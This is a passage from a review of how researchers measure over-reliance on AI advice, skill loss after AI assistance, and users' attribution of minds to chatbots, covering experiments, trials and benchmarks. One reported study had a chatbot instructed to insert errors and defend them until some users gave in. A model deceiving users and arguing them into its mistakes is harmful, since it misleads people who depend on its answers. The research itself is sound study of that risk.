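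Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias", but it isn't obviously harmful. The unassisted baseline criterion was 1.16, which means that people were very reluctant to say a theme was present. The recommendations made them less reluctant, but still reluctant. If themes were present half the time and both kinds of error were equally bad, a criterion of 0 would be best, and the shift would be in the right direction. But in a forensic investigation, the setting that inspired the task, a false alarm could mean accusing an innocent person. The study is most useful for showing that two groups with the same accuracy can make different mistakes.

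### Why conversation breaks the measures

All of these measures need a moment before the advice, a moment after it, and advice that is either right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues explain why conversations with a language model often lack all three.

A conversation may have no single point at which the user makes a decision. An AI assistant can influence a doctor by asking about allergies before it recommends anything, and by the time it names a diagnosis, she may no longer have an independent view to record. An evaluator can interrupt her to record a first answer, but this may change what follows, much as having users try each question alone first changed the results in ChatBench.

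The assistant's text may also be partly right. If the doctor accepts its reasoning about the calf but rejects its conclusion, it isn't clear whether she relied on the assistant. The same is true if she copies most of a referral letter but corrects the one sentence that mattered. Some questions also have no agreed right answer, such as how much a frightened patient should hear before the scan.

The first of three proposals by Ibrahim and colleagues is to measure how much of the model's output people use, for example by counting the words or suggestions they adopt. This works for writing and planning, where the output isn't just one recommendation. But it doesn't show whether people were right to use the output, or how much each use matters, and adopting one wrong drug dose matters more than copying a page of phrasing.

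They also propose judging reliance by what happens to the user rather than by whether the output was correct. People rely appropriately if they use the model and achieve their goal, and over-rely if they use it and fail. They under-rely if they fail without the model but would have succeeded with it. This makes it possible to study tasks with no answer key. But a person can take good advice and still be unlucky, and someone who fails with the model might have failed without it too. An evaluator can't see both outcomes for the same person on the same occasion, so a fair test would randomly assign some people to work without the model and compare the groups.

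The remaining proposal is to collect other evidence alongside these measures. When people search for information, this could include whether they open the sources or ask follow-up questions, and how confident they are in their final answer. When they seek personal advice, it could include their mood and how satisfied they are with the decision, although emotional dependence takes longer to appear. None of these measures over-reliance by itself, since someone may, for example, leave the sources unopened because she already knows their contents.

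### Planting errors in the conversation

Researchers can plant mistakes, called seeded errors, in a system's output during a realistic conversation to see whether users catch them. Because the researchers know where the errors are and what the right answers should be, they can check which errors remain in the finished work without interrupting the user to ask for a first answer.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, studied over-reliance in 77 people, most of them young adults. Participants used a chatbot based on GPT-4 to rank 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarise a 700-word scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers instructed the chatbot to give a wrong ranking, misstate 11 details of the article and include 20 errors in its travel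 advice, such as false admission prices. The chatbot defended these errors if anyone questioned them.

For the summary and the trip, the over-reliance score was the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's work. For the survival task, participants ranked items both with and without the chatbot, and the score reflected how much further their ranking was from the expert one when they used the chatbot. A browser extension recorded their clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting. Liu and colleagues divided these records into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, used software to group similar ones, and looked for groups that came mainly from people with high or low scores. They found five patterns of behaviour.

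| Behaviour | People with low over-reliance | People with high over-reliance | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text | Pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Trip |
| Reading the task | Read it closely at the start | No corresponding pattern | Summary and trip |
| Consulting the chatbot's answer | Read it, then ranked the items on their own | Went back to it for each item | Survival |
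| Editing | Changed specific words and sentences | Scrolled quickly and moved long blocks of text | Summary |
| Hesitating | No corresponding pattern | Paused, questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer | Survival |

Only nine participants showed the hesitation pattern, in which they questioned the chatbot and then accepted its error. One explained that they had argued with it until "it convinced me." An evaluator who saw only the follow-up questions might have taken them as a sign of healthy scepticism. The chatbot had instructions not to back down, so a model that admits its mistakes might have produced a different result.

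The study does not estimate how often people over-rely on chatbots in everyday life. Liu and colleagues told participants to use the model, limited each task to 15 minutes and adjusted the difficulty so that people would need its help to finish. They acknowledge that frequent pasting under these conditions may simply be good time management. Each pattern also appeared in only one or two of the tasks, and the researchers say they have too little data to predict over-reliance from behaviour.

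A participant who writes a very short summary may leave out a planted error without noticing it, and will get the same score as one who checked the article. Each stretch of behaviour also gets the score for the whole task, so the analysis can't establish that a particular paste introduced a particular error.

These scores also could not detect under-reliance, because somebody who distrusted everything the chatbot wrote would score very well. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes a design that avoids this problem. Participants reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three with planted errors and two without. Missing an error counted as over-reliance, and correcting or doubting a sound draft counted as under-reliance. Adding a few error-free tasks takes little effort, and without them a study cannot distinguish suspicion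 from good judgment.

### Stated preferences and real money

People's own reports of how much they rely on an AI are a weak guide to their behaviour, although collecting them is much easier than planting errors. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between self-reported reliance and how often people followed the AI's recommendations, which means self-reports accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they did so.

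The gap was wider still in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with live conversations and real money. Participants were entered in a lottery for £97 and decided how they would split the prize between themselves and a malaria charity if they won. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. Before deciding, participants chatted with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, or received no advice. The analysis included 572 people, counting those who served as advisers.

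People rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by more than 0.9 standard deviations on each scale, and were more likely to say that its advice had changed their minds. But they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to nobody, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The amount people said before the chat that they would give strongly predicted what they gave after it.

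An evaluator relying on the ratings would have wrongly concluded that the AI was far more influential than the human advisers. Testing the model without users would also have been misleading. When Maier and colleagues put the donation decision directly to the model, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. The researchers think the model had adapted to its users' views.

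This is fairly weak evidence that AI advice has no effect on donations. The statistical support for no difference from the no-advice condition was slight, and larger donations by some people could have offset smaller ones by others in the average. A donation also has no correct amount, so the experiment measured influence rather than over-reliance. The experiment does give evaluators a good reason to include a decision, even a small one, with real consequences for the participant alongside any questionnaire.

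### Whether better models will solve the problem

Ibrahim and colleagues consider the objection that over-reliance will disappear as models improve, because people will have fewer wrong answers to accept. They reply that errors become harder to notice as a model's output becomes more convincing, and that people should still oversee AI for legal and social reasons. Both points can be correct, because a model can make fewer mistakes while the remaining ones become harder to catch.

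In the hundred decisions, wrong advice contradicted the doctors' right answers ten times, and they switched to the wrong answer six times. Suppose a better assistant wrongly contradicts them only twice, but they are so used to it being right that they switch both times. Harmful switches fall from six to two, and relative self-reliance falls from 0.40 to 0. Patients are better off, even though the doctors no longer catch the assistant's mistakes. If the doctors then consult the assistant on five times as many cases, harmful switches rise to ten.

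Experiments show people struggling with a model's remaining errors, but the results need careful interpretation. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants worked on 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. Assistance raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and made no significant difference where it was wrong. The researchers see this as over-reliance, since people who saw the model's wrong answers adopted them more than half the time. But many of these people might have got the questions wrong anyway, since assistance didn't significantly lower accuracy on them.

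*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that the forms of assistance that helped people most when the model was right also harmed them most when it was wrong. The study used a fact-checking task, again limited to cases in which the model was unsure. Showing people the evidence but not the model's verdict reduced over-reliance without any improvement in the model. Their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the model's judgment was correct and did not fall where it was incorrect.

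To test Ibrahim and colleagues' reply directly, researchers would have to give similar people a weaker and a stronger model and compare how often they catch each one's mistakes. The result probably depends on what kind of mistakes the stronger model still makes. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if an AI is more accurate than its user and its errors follow no pattern that anyone could recognise, the user should always follow it. Accepting an occasional wrong answer would then not be a failure of judgment, because the user would still get more answers right overall.

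The doctor, however, has examined the patient and may have noticed something that she didn't type. If she lets the assistant override what she saw, she is over-relying on it. Whether she would still know what a swollen calf meant after years of consulting it is a separate question, and answering it requires testing her without the assistant.

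## Testing what people can do once the AI is taken away

An unaided test measures what people can do after the AI has gone. To find out whether using the assistant affects doctors' own diagnostic skill, an evaluator would:

1. Ask a group of doctors to diagnose some cases alone, as a baseline.
2. Randomly choose half of them to work on a second set of cases with the assistant, while the others work on the same cases without it.
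3. Take the assistant away.
4. Ask all the doctors to diagnose a final set of similar cases alone, and compare the two groups.

The baseline lets the evaluator check whether the groups started out equally skilled. Random assignment is necessary because doctors who choose to use an assistant may differ from those who don't. The doctors without the assistant also get practice in the second step, so they may improve. A gap at the end could mean that the assisted doctors got worse, or only that they improved less. Comparing each group's final results with its baseline helps distinguish these possibilities, as long as the first and last sets of cases are equally hard.

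The doctors' scores while they have the assistant don't show how well they would do without it. If the assistant is right 95% of the time and they copy every answer, they will score 95% whether they would score 90% or 20% alone.

In a randomised trial at a Turkish high school, scores with the AI and scores without it moved in opposite directions. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which involved nearly 1,000 students. According to PsyPost, it ran in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute maths sessions. Some students practised with only their notes and textbook. Others also had one of two chatbots based on GPT-4: GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which had instructions designed to protect learning.

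*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. Once the chatbots were taken away, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had a chatbot, a harm that the practice scores alone would not have revealed. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented this loss.

### Giving up after a quarter of an hour

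Much shorter use of AI can also affect what people do without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 adults recruited online. Each session lasted about 13 to 15 minutes. The first two experiments used fraction problems, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college admission test.

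In the first experiment, participants solved 12 problems and then three more. Everyone got the same problems and saw the correct solution after each wrong answer. One group also had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems, but lost it for the last three. The researchers had given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply.

To measure persistence, Liu and colleagues gave every participant a "skip" button. Wrong answers carried no penalty and pay did not depend on performance, so they treated skipping as a decision not to try. In the reading experiment, they also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because that was too short a time to read the texts.

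The table gives the results for the final three problems, which everyone did alone. The effect size is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary).

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group / control | Skipped: AI group / control | Effect size: solving / skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | 0.45 / 0.27 |
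| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 0.20 / 0.10 (not significant) |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 0.42 / 0.42 |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could pass that check by copying from the AI. As a result, they excluded 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. In the second experiment, they fixed this by basing exclusions on three easy problems given to everyone beforehand. The gap between the groups in the share of problems solved then shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the gap in the share skipped was small enough to be due to chance.

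A skipped problem also counts as unsolved, so the measures of skipping and solving overlap. In each experiment, the extra skipping is about half the size of the gap in solving. Some of that gap may therefore reflect less willingness to try rather than less ability.

How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People chose how to use the AI, so this comparison, unlike the main one, isn't randomised. The groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but its problems were easy and might not have revealed differences in ability or motivation.

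### Annoyance at losing the AI

Someone who has just lost an assistant that did all the work may skip the next problem out of irritation. Participants knew that the AI would be missing for some problems, but not when it would go. In the second and third experiments, Liu and colleagues also gave the control group a sidebar, with worked examples or reading tips, and removed it at the same point. This controls for the sudden change on the screen but not very well for annoyance, because participants lose little when three examples they have already seen disappear.

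Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder. They also suggest that people who don't work alone never learn what they can do. The experiments did not test either explanation, and the first is hard to separate from annoyance. An evaluator could tell a random half of the participants exactly when the AI will disappear, or pay for correct answers in the final part. If the gap vanished then, lost ability would be an unlikely explanation.

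### Working alone while help is available

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) used a design with fewer of these problems. Participants knew which part of the session would include AI help, had short breaks between parts and earned a bonus for correct answers throughout. The researchers also looked at how much participants kept working on their own when AI help was available.

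Wu and colleagues analysed data from 124 people who worked on logic puzzles, in which they had to put six objects in an order that satisfied five rules. Participants worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without access to help, and then alone again. They earned one point for each puzzle they solved. Wu and colleagues randomly assigned them to a group with no help, a group that lost 0.1 points per request for help, or a group that lost 0.18. For each request, a simulated assistant revealed the correct position of one object. The assistant was always right and couldn't discuss anything, so it was far simpler than a thought partner.

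The researchers scored performance as correctly placed objects per minute. All three groups improved between the first and last parts, by 1.95 without help, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. On average, people with access to AI did not lose skill, although they may have gained less. Even the difference between cheap help and no help was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The groups were about equally accurate at the end, but the cheap-help group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without help.

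Wu and colleagues measured independent work by each person's "solo share", the proportion of time on a puzzle before the first request for help. Someone who works for 90 seconds, asks for help and finishes 30 seconds later has a solo share of 0.75. People with a higher solo share improved more, after accounting for starting skill. The researchers' model predicts 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers later for an extra minute of solo work during the 20 minutes. The number of requests for help was almost unrelated to improvement.

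This evidence is modest. The range of plausible values for the solo-share effect only just excluded zero. The researchers also randomised the availability and price of help but not how long people worked before asking for it, so more motivated people may have both worked alone for longer and improved more. But the measure is easy to collect, since it only requires recording when people ask for help as well as how often.

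### Learning something new with an assistant

A programmer who uses AI to work with unfamiliar code may finish the job without learning how the code works. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in a randomised trial with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. They then took a quiz without AI on the concepts they had just used. (Anthropic, where Tamkin works, sells AI models that write code, but the assistant in the trial ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o.)

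The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The effect size was 0.74, larger than in any of the experiments by Liu and colleagues, though a trial this small can't estimate it precisely. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could be chance. Nobody knew Trio beforehand, so the quiz measured how much people had learned rather than forgotten.

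The groups differed most on debugging, or finding and explaining errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned to debug.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| What they did with the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
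|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

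These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach. Still, the pattern resembles the results for people who asked for hints about fractions and people who worked longer on a puzzle before asking for help. The school trial gives stronger support, because Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned students to different kinds of help, and the version with safeguards did much less harm. AI-written help can also increase learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people doing maths problems, reports a learning gain of 17% with ChatGPT's hints and 1.85% with no help.

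In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check compliance. Secret AI use during practice makes the two groups more alike, and during the final test it can hide a lack of skill in either group. An evaluator who only asks people not to use AI can't tell how much secret use has distorted the result.

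### Doctors after months of AI use

Experiments lasting an hour can't show what happens to doctors who use AI every day. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of lost skill at four centres in Poland. Doctors there used colonoscopies, which examine the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres had introduced AI that points out possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

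The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648. The researchers said in The Hospitalist that each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior."

The study was observational, however, and *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that seasonal variation, longer-term trends or a different mix of patients could also explain the fall. For example, if doctors saved the AI for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, they would find fewer in the remaining procedures even if their skill hadn't changed.

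A later trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI, and measured the share of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among less experienced doctors, this rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after the AI was removed. After adjustment for differences between patients, the rate after removal was no better or worse than the rate before AI. Experienced doctors' rates barely changed, from 28.3% before AI to 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards.

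This trial wasn't randomised either, because every doctor went through the stages in the same order. It also doesn't rule out a moderate loss, since the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The AI hadn't helped these doctors find more polyps, so they may not have relied on it much. The Norwegian doctors had also stopped using AI, whereas the Polish centres were still using it for other procedures. Doctors who alternate between working with and without AI may search less carefully whenever it is off, but recover once they stop using it altogether. That would explain why the two results differ, though neither study tested it.

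### When handing over the work is sensible

Losing a skill to a tool matters only if someone still needs the skill. A doctor who forgets long division because she has a calculator is no worse a doctor. Most of the adults who did fractions in Liu and colleagues' study would probably be no worse off if they forgot how. The researchers reply that children need fractions before they can learn algebra, which is a good reason to worry about schools but a weaker reason to worry about the adults they tested.

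The case for delegating to AI is stronger when people already have the skill. Anthropic says that in its earlier observational research, AI cut the time for some work tasks by 80%, and that people already knew how to do those tasks. The company thinks AI may speed up work that uses existing skills but make new ones harder to learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) also distinguishes people who have already formed their skills from those still developing them. A trainee who has never learned to diagnose a clot can't do it themselves when the assistant is wrong. But if the Polish result reflects a real loss of skill, even long experience doesn't fully protect people.

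People most need to keep the skill of checking the AI, because the AI can't be trusted to check itself. Shen and Tamkin chose their quiz questions with this in mind, testing debugging, reading code and understanding concepts. They left out writing code, partly because a programmer can easily look up the correct syntax. The doctor could likewise let the assistant list the possible causes of breathlessness, but she still has to notice the swollen calf, know that it makes a clot more likely and recognise when the assistant hasn't taken it into account. She also needs to know when a case is beyond her.

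An unaided test should therefore focus on the abilities people will need when the AI is wrong or unavailable. It could also directly test how well people check the AI's answers. In the last step, the evaluator would show both groups of doctors an assistant's diagnoses, some with deliberate errors, and see whether the doctors who had been using the assistant caught fewer of them. Since this gives the doctors AI output again, they should also diagnose some cases without any.

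### A passing dip or a lasting loss

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, and Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz straight after the programming tasks, so neither trial shows whether the gap would have remained the next day. But Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025) that found lasting losses among undergraduates after AI-assisted coursework.

To find out, an evaluator would test both groups again after a day, a week and perhaps a few months, using new problems of equal difficulty. If the gap disappears overnight, annoyance or tiredness is a likely cause. If it remains, the evaluator would give both groups the same amount of practice without AI. People who are just rusty should catch up quickly, so a gap that remains after a lot of practice would be much stronger evidence of lasting loss. The evaluator also has to record what participants do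 between tests, since few people will stop using chatbots for months for a study.

Repeating a short experiment won't show the effects of years of use. Hospitals that plan to introduce AI gradually could learn more by choosing at random which doctors get it first, then having all the doctors, with or without access, do some procedures without it at regular intervals. The doctors still waiting for access would provide the comparison group that the Polish and Norwegian studies lacked.

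## Measuring whether users attribute a mind and intentions to the system

A doctor can keep all her skills and still believe that her AI assistant remembers last week's patient or worries about this one. Human-like cues in the assistant's replies are a poor guide to such beliefs, so an evaluator has to measure the cues and the beliefs separately. The evaluator can count the cues from a transcript alone, but has to question the doctor or watch what she does to learn about her beliefs.

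### Counting human-like cues

Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built an automated test called AnthroBench that looks for 14 cues. Some are signs of being a person, such as saying "I" or mentioning a childhood. Others are claims to have a body, or inner states such as emotions and desires. The rest build a relationship with the user, for example by showing empathy or calling the user a friend. The test has four steps:

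1. The researchers wrote 120 opening questions, such as what the chatbot most liked doing as a child.
2. A language model adapted each question to eight scenarios, two in each of four domains: friendship, life coaching, career development and general planning.
3. A simulated user opened a conversation with each of the 960 resulting messages and kept it going for five turns.
4. Three language models from different companies labelled every reply for 13 of the cues, and a program counted the first-person pronouns. A cue counted as present if at least two of the three models found it.

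In one conversation, a simulated user who was anxious at parties asked how the model coped. The model replied, "For me, I've found it helpful to take some deep breaths." Many of the openings invite this kind of answer, so the test does not estimate how often cues appear in everyday use. Its results also depend on how well a simulated user stands in for a person. Using other simulated users changed the exact frequencies but not the ranking of the main categories.

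The published scores are for four models from 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large) and are now mainly of historical interest. In all four, the most common cues were relationship-building and the use of "I", and cues were most frequent in the friendship and life-coaching conversations. The timing of the cues remains more relevant to test design. For nine of the 14 cues, at least half of first appearances came after the opening reply, so a single-prompt test would have missed them. Once a model had shown one cue, it was also more likely to show others in its next reply.

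Some cues are much easier to recognise than others. The researchers asked people to label a sample of replies and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.616 for claims of personal history but only 0.111 for empathy. For explicit references to a friendship or romance, raters agreed 96% of the time, yet alpha was 0.101, because such references are rare and people can agree on most replies by answering "no". The labelling models generally agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, but this is weak support for the empathy labels, since people's agreement on empathy was only slightly above chance. An evaluator can therefore put more weight on a count of personal-history claims than on a count of empathetic remarks.

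### Do the cues change what people think?

To check whether their cues matter to real users, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues had 1,101 people chat for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. They instructed one version to behave as if it were sentient and had a body, a past and emotions, for example by accepting a user's invitation to go for a run. They told the other to avoid the word "I" and never imply that it had feelings or experiences.

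Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot on four five-point scales. The average was 4.00 for the version with many cues and 3.25 for the plain one. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person who used the version with many cues would have given the higher rating about 71% of the time, counting ties as half.

This shows that adding many cues together makes a chatbot seem more human, but not that a small difference in AnthroBench scores between two ordinary products would change what their users believe. People rated the version without the cues near the neutral point of 3, rather than as a mere machine. It scored 3.01 on the scale from machine-like to human-like and 3.23 on the scale from unconscious to conscious.

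Cues also differ in how human they make a system seem. Freire and colleagues describe an experiment by Cohn and others in which replacing "the system" with "I" did not make a system seem more human overall. They describe another, by Park and others, in which empathetic language made a chatbot seem more human when it was openly presented as a chatbot, but not when it had a human name. Simply counting cues would therefore be misleading, especially since "I" is one of the most common.

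### What the questions can mistake for belief

Researchers use several kinds of evidence to find out what people believe about a system. Each can suggest a belief that the person doesn't hold.

| Method | Example | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness scale | Rate the chatbot from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely human-like) | Praise for fluent writing |
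| Mind-perception scale | "To what extent do you think ChatGPT is capable of planning?" (1 to 100) | A description of what the system can do, with no view about a mind |
| Open question | Did anything specific make you feel you were talking to a human? | The question itself suggested the idea |
| Free description | Describe your impression of the chatbot in a few sentences | Figures of speech |
| Behaviour | The user says "please" or shares a secret | Courtesy, or relief that no person is listening |

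The four scales in the AnthroBench study come from the Godspeed questionnaire, which researchers developed for rating robots. They run from fake to natural, machine-like to human-like, unconscious to conscious, and artificial to lifelike. Averaging them is convenient but mixes different judgments. A doctor might rate her assistant "completely natural" because it writes well, yet be certain that it feels nothing.

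Mind-perception scales avoid some of this confusion by asking about separate capacities. They usually distinguish agency, such as planning and self-control, from experience, such as pain and pleasure. In the study of advice about country populations described earlier, Colombatto and colleagues asked about ten capacities of each kind. They called the first group "intelligence" and included memory and reasoning in it, while the experience group included fear, guilt and happiness. ChatGPT's average rating was 59 out of 100 for intelligence and 12 for experience. Higher intelligence ratings went with taking the advice more often and higher experience ratings with taking it slightly less often, a difference that a single score for "having a mind" would have hidden.

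The wording of a question may also affect how many people seem to believe that a chatbot is conscious. When Colombatto and colleagues asked US adults to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 to 100, 43% chose the lowest rating and the median was 6. In the first of two experiments by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 75% of people in ten countries rated a chatbot as conscious or somewhat conscious on a five-point scale. Wording may not explain the whole gap, because the participants were different and those in the ten-country study had just talked with the chatbot. But "conscious" can also mean alert or attentive, and some people may use it that way about a chatbot that follows what they say.

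Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also asked people to explain in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not. About 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% whether the chatbot understood their perspective and 23% its response speed. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. The researchers conclude that people judge human-likeness by how the chatbot interacts rather than by whether it has an inner life. They also conclude that survey questions may prompt people to endorse ideas they would not have raised themselves. Both conclusions are plausible, but someone can believe that a chatbot is conscious without naming that as the reason it seemed human. The percentages are approximate, because a language model coded the answers and agreed only moderately with human coders.

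Asking one set of questions may influence the answers to the next. In Colombatto and colleagues' study, people who did the advice task first gave ChatGPT an average consciousness rating of 24, compared with 19 for those who gave their ratings first, although the evidence for a real difference was weak. In a follow-up to their experiment with videos about language models, Chen and colleagues randomised the order in which 604 people answered factual questions and rated mental capacities. Randomising the order lets an evaluator check whether one task influences the other, though it doesn't remove the influence.

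### Figures of speech and good manners

What people write without being asked about minds may seem more revealing. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues had participants describe their chatbot in a short paragraph and scored the descriptions with a measure called AnthroScore. It hides each mention of the chatbot and uses a language model to estimate which pronouns would fit in the gap:

AnthroScore = log [P(human pronoun) / P(non-human pronoun)]

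The median description was about four times as likely to take a human pronoun as a non-human one after a chat with the cue-heavy version, and three times as likely after a chat with the plain version. All participants knew they were talking to an AI, so even a strong tilt towards human pronouns does not mean they believed they were talking to a person. Someone who writes that the chatbot "wanted to help" may be speaking figuratively, as people do when they say their car doesn't want to start.

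According to *The Embodied Hijack*, a systematic review found that people consistently attribute beliefs, intentions and goals to artificial systems even though they acknowledge that the systems have none. When a user talks about the system as if it had a mind, an evaluator should therefore ask what the user means. If a doctor says that her AI assistant understood her, the evaluator can ask whether she means that it answered the right question or that it was aware of her. The evaluator should ask everyone the same follow-up question, and ask it after all the other measures so that it doesn't affect their results.

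Users' behaviour is ambiguous evidence of whether they attribute a mind to the system. A doctor may thank her AI assistant because she thanks everyone, or because she messages it in the same window as her colleagues. A patient may tell a chatbot how much he drinks because he sees it as a friend, or because he is glad that no person will hear about it. To separate habit from belief, an evaluator could randomly assign people to a plain or a human-like version and see whether their manners or disclosures differ. Even if they do, the human-like version may have drawn out more disclosure just by asking more personal questions.

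Behaviour is better evidence that a user attributes a mind to the system when it requires a sacrifice from the user and makes little sense without that belief. Freire and colleagues describe an analysis of 582 Reddit posts about the companion chatbot Replika, in which some users put what they saw as the chatbot's needs ahead of their own, which good manners don't easily explain. But because people chose whether to post, the analysis cannot show how common such behaviour is.

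### Human-like design in different countries

The two experiments by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues combined several of these methods. In the first, 1,100 people chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes in their own language. About 68% rated it somewhat or completely human-like. The average rating was 3.98 out of 5 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. People in some countries may be more inclined to choose high ratings, so this gap may not reflect a difference in belief.

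The second experiment is more informative about design because it randomly assigned people to different versions of the chatbot within each country. It included 400 people from each of Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States, and varied two sets of features:

- **Design characteristics:** the human-like version had a name such as Alex, a human emoji, a casual tone, and replies that varied in speed and length. The machine-like version had a robot emoji and a neutral, consistent style.
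- **Conversational sociability:** the sociable version was warm and empathetic, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The other kept to facts and the task.

Human-like design alone raised the human-likeness rating by 0.20 points on the five-point scale, sociability alone by 0.18 and both together by 0.39, compared with the version that had neither. People also wrote more to the version with both, with an effect size of 0.25. The chatbot also wrote more in this version, though nobody had instructed it to, so people may partly have been responding to longer messages.

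In the game, each participant started with 100 points, worth real money, and could send any number to the chatbot. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the chatbot decided how many to return. Someone who sent 50 would finish with 125 if the chatbot returned 75 of the resulting 150, and with 50 if it returned nothing. People sent no more points to the most human-like version of the chatbot than to the least human-like one, and self-reported trust did not rise overall either.

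The version with both sets of features seemed significantly more human to users in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. In Brazil, human-like features increased engagement, self-reported trust and the tendency to see the chatbot as a friend. In Japan, the version with human-like design but little sociability lowered self-reported trust, made people less willing to use the chatbot again and made it seem less like a friend. The researchers suggest that Japanese users may be more alert to inauthenticity because they are more familiar with human-like machines.

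This explanation is speculative, and so are the country differences themselves. Each version had only about 100 users per country, too few to detect small effects reliably. The researchers estimated the effects of three versions on six outcomes in six countries, or 108 effects in all, and about five of these would look significant by chance even if the design changed nothing. They present the country results as exploratory. They had also written an analysis plan in advance but, because of an upload error, did not formally register it before collecting data. (Three of the four authors work for Google, which develops chatbots.)

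### Whether human-like cues raise reliance

These results count against the simple claim that making a chatbot more human-like makes people trust it more. But participants had been told that the chatbot wanted to maximise its own points, so the game measured whether they expected it to share. A more human-like chatbot might seem both kinder and greedier, and the two impressions could cancel out. Sending points to a chatbot is also quite different from accepting its diagnosis, because the doctor has to judge whether her assistant is right, regardless of how generous it seems.

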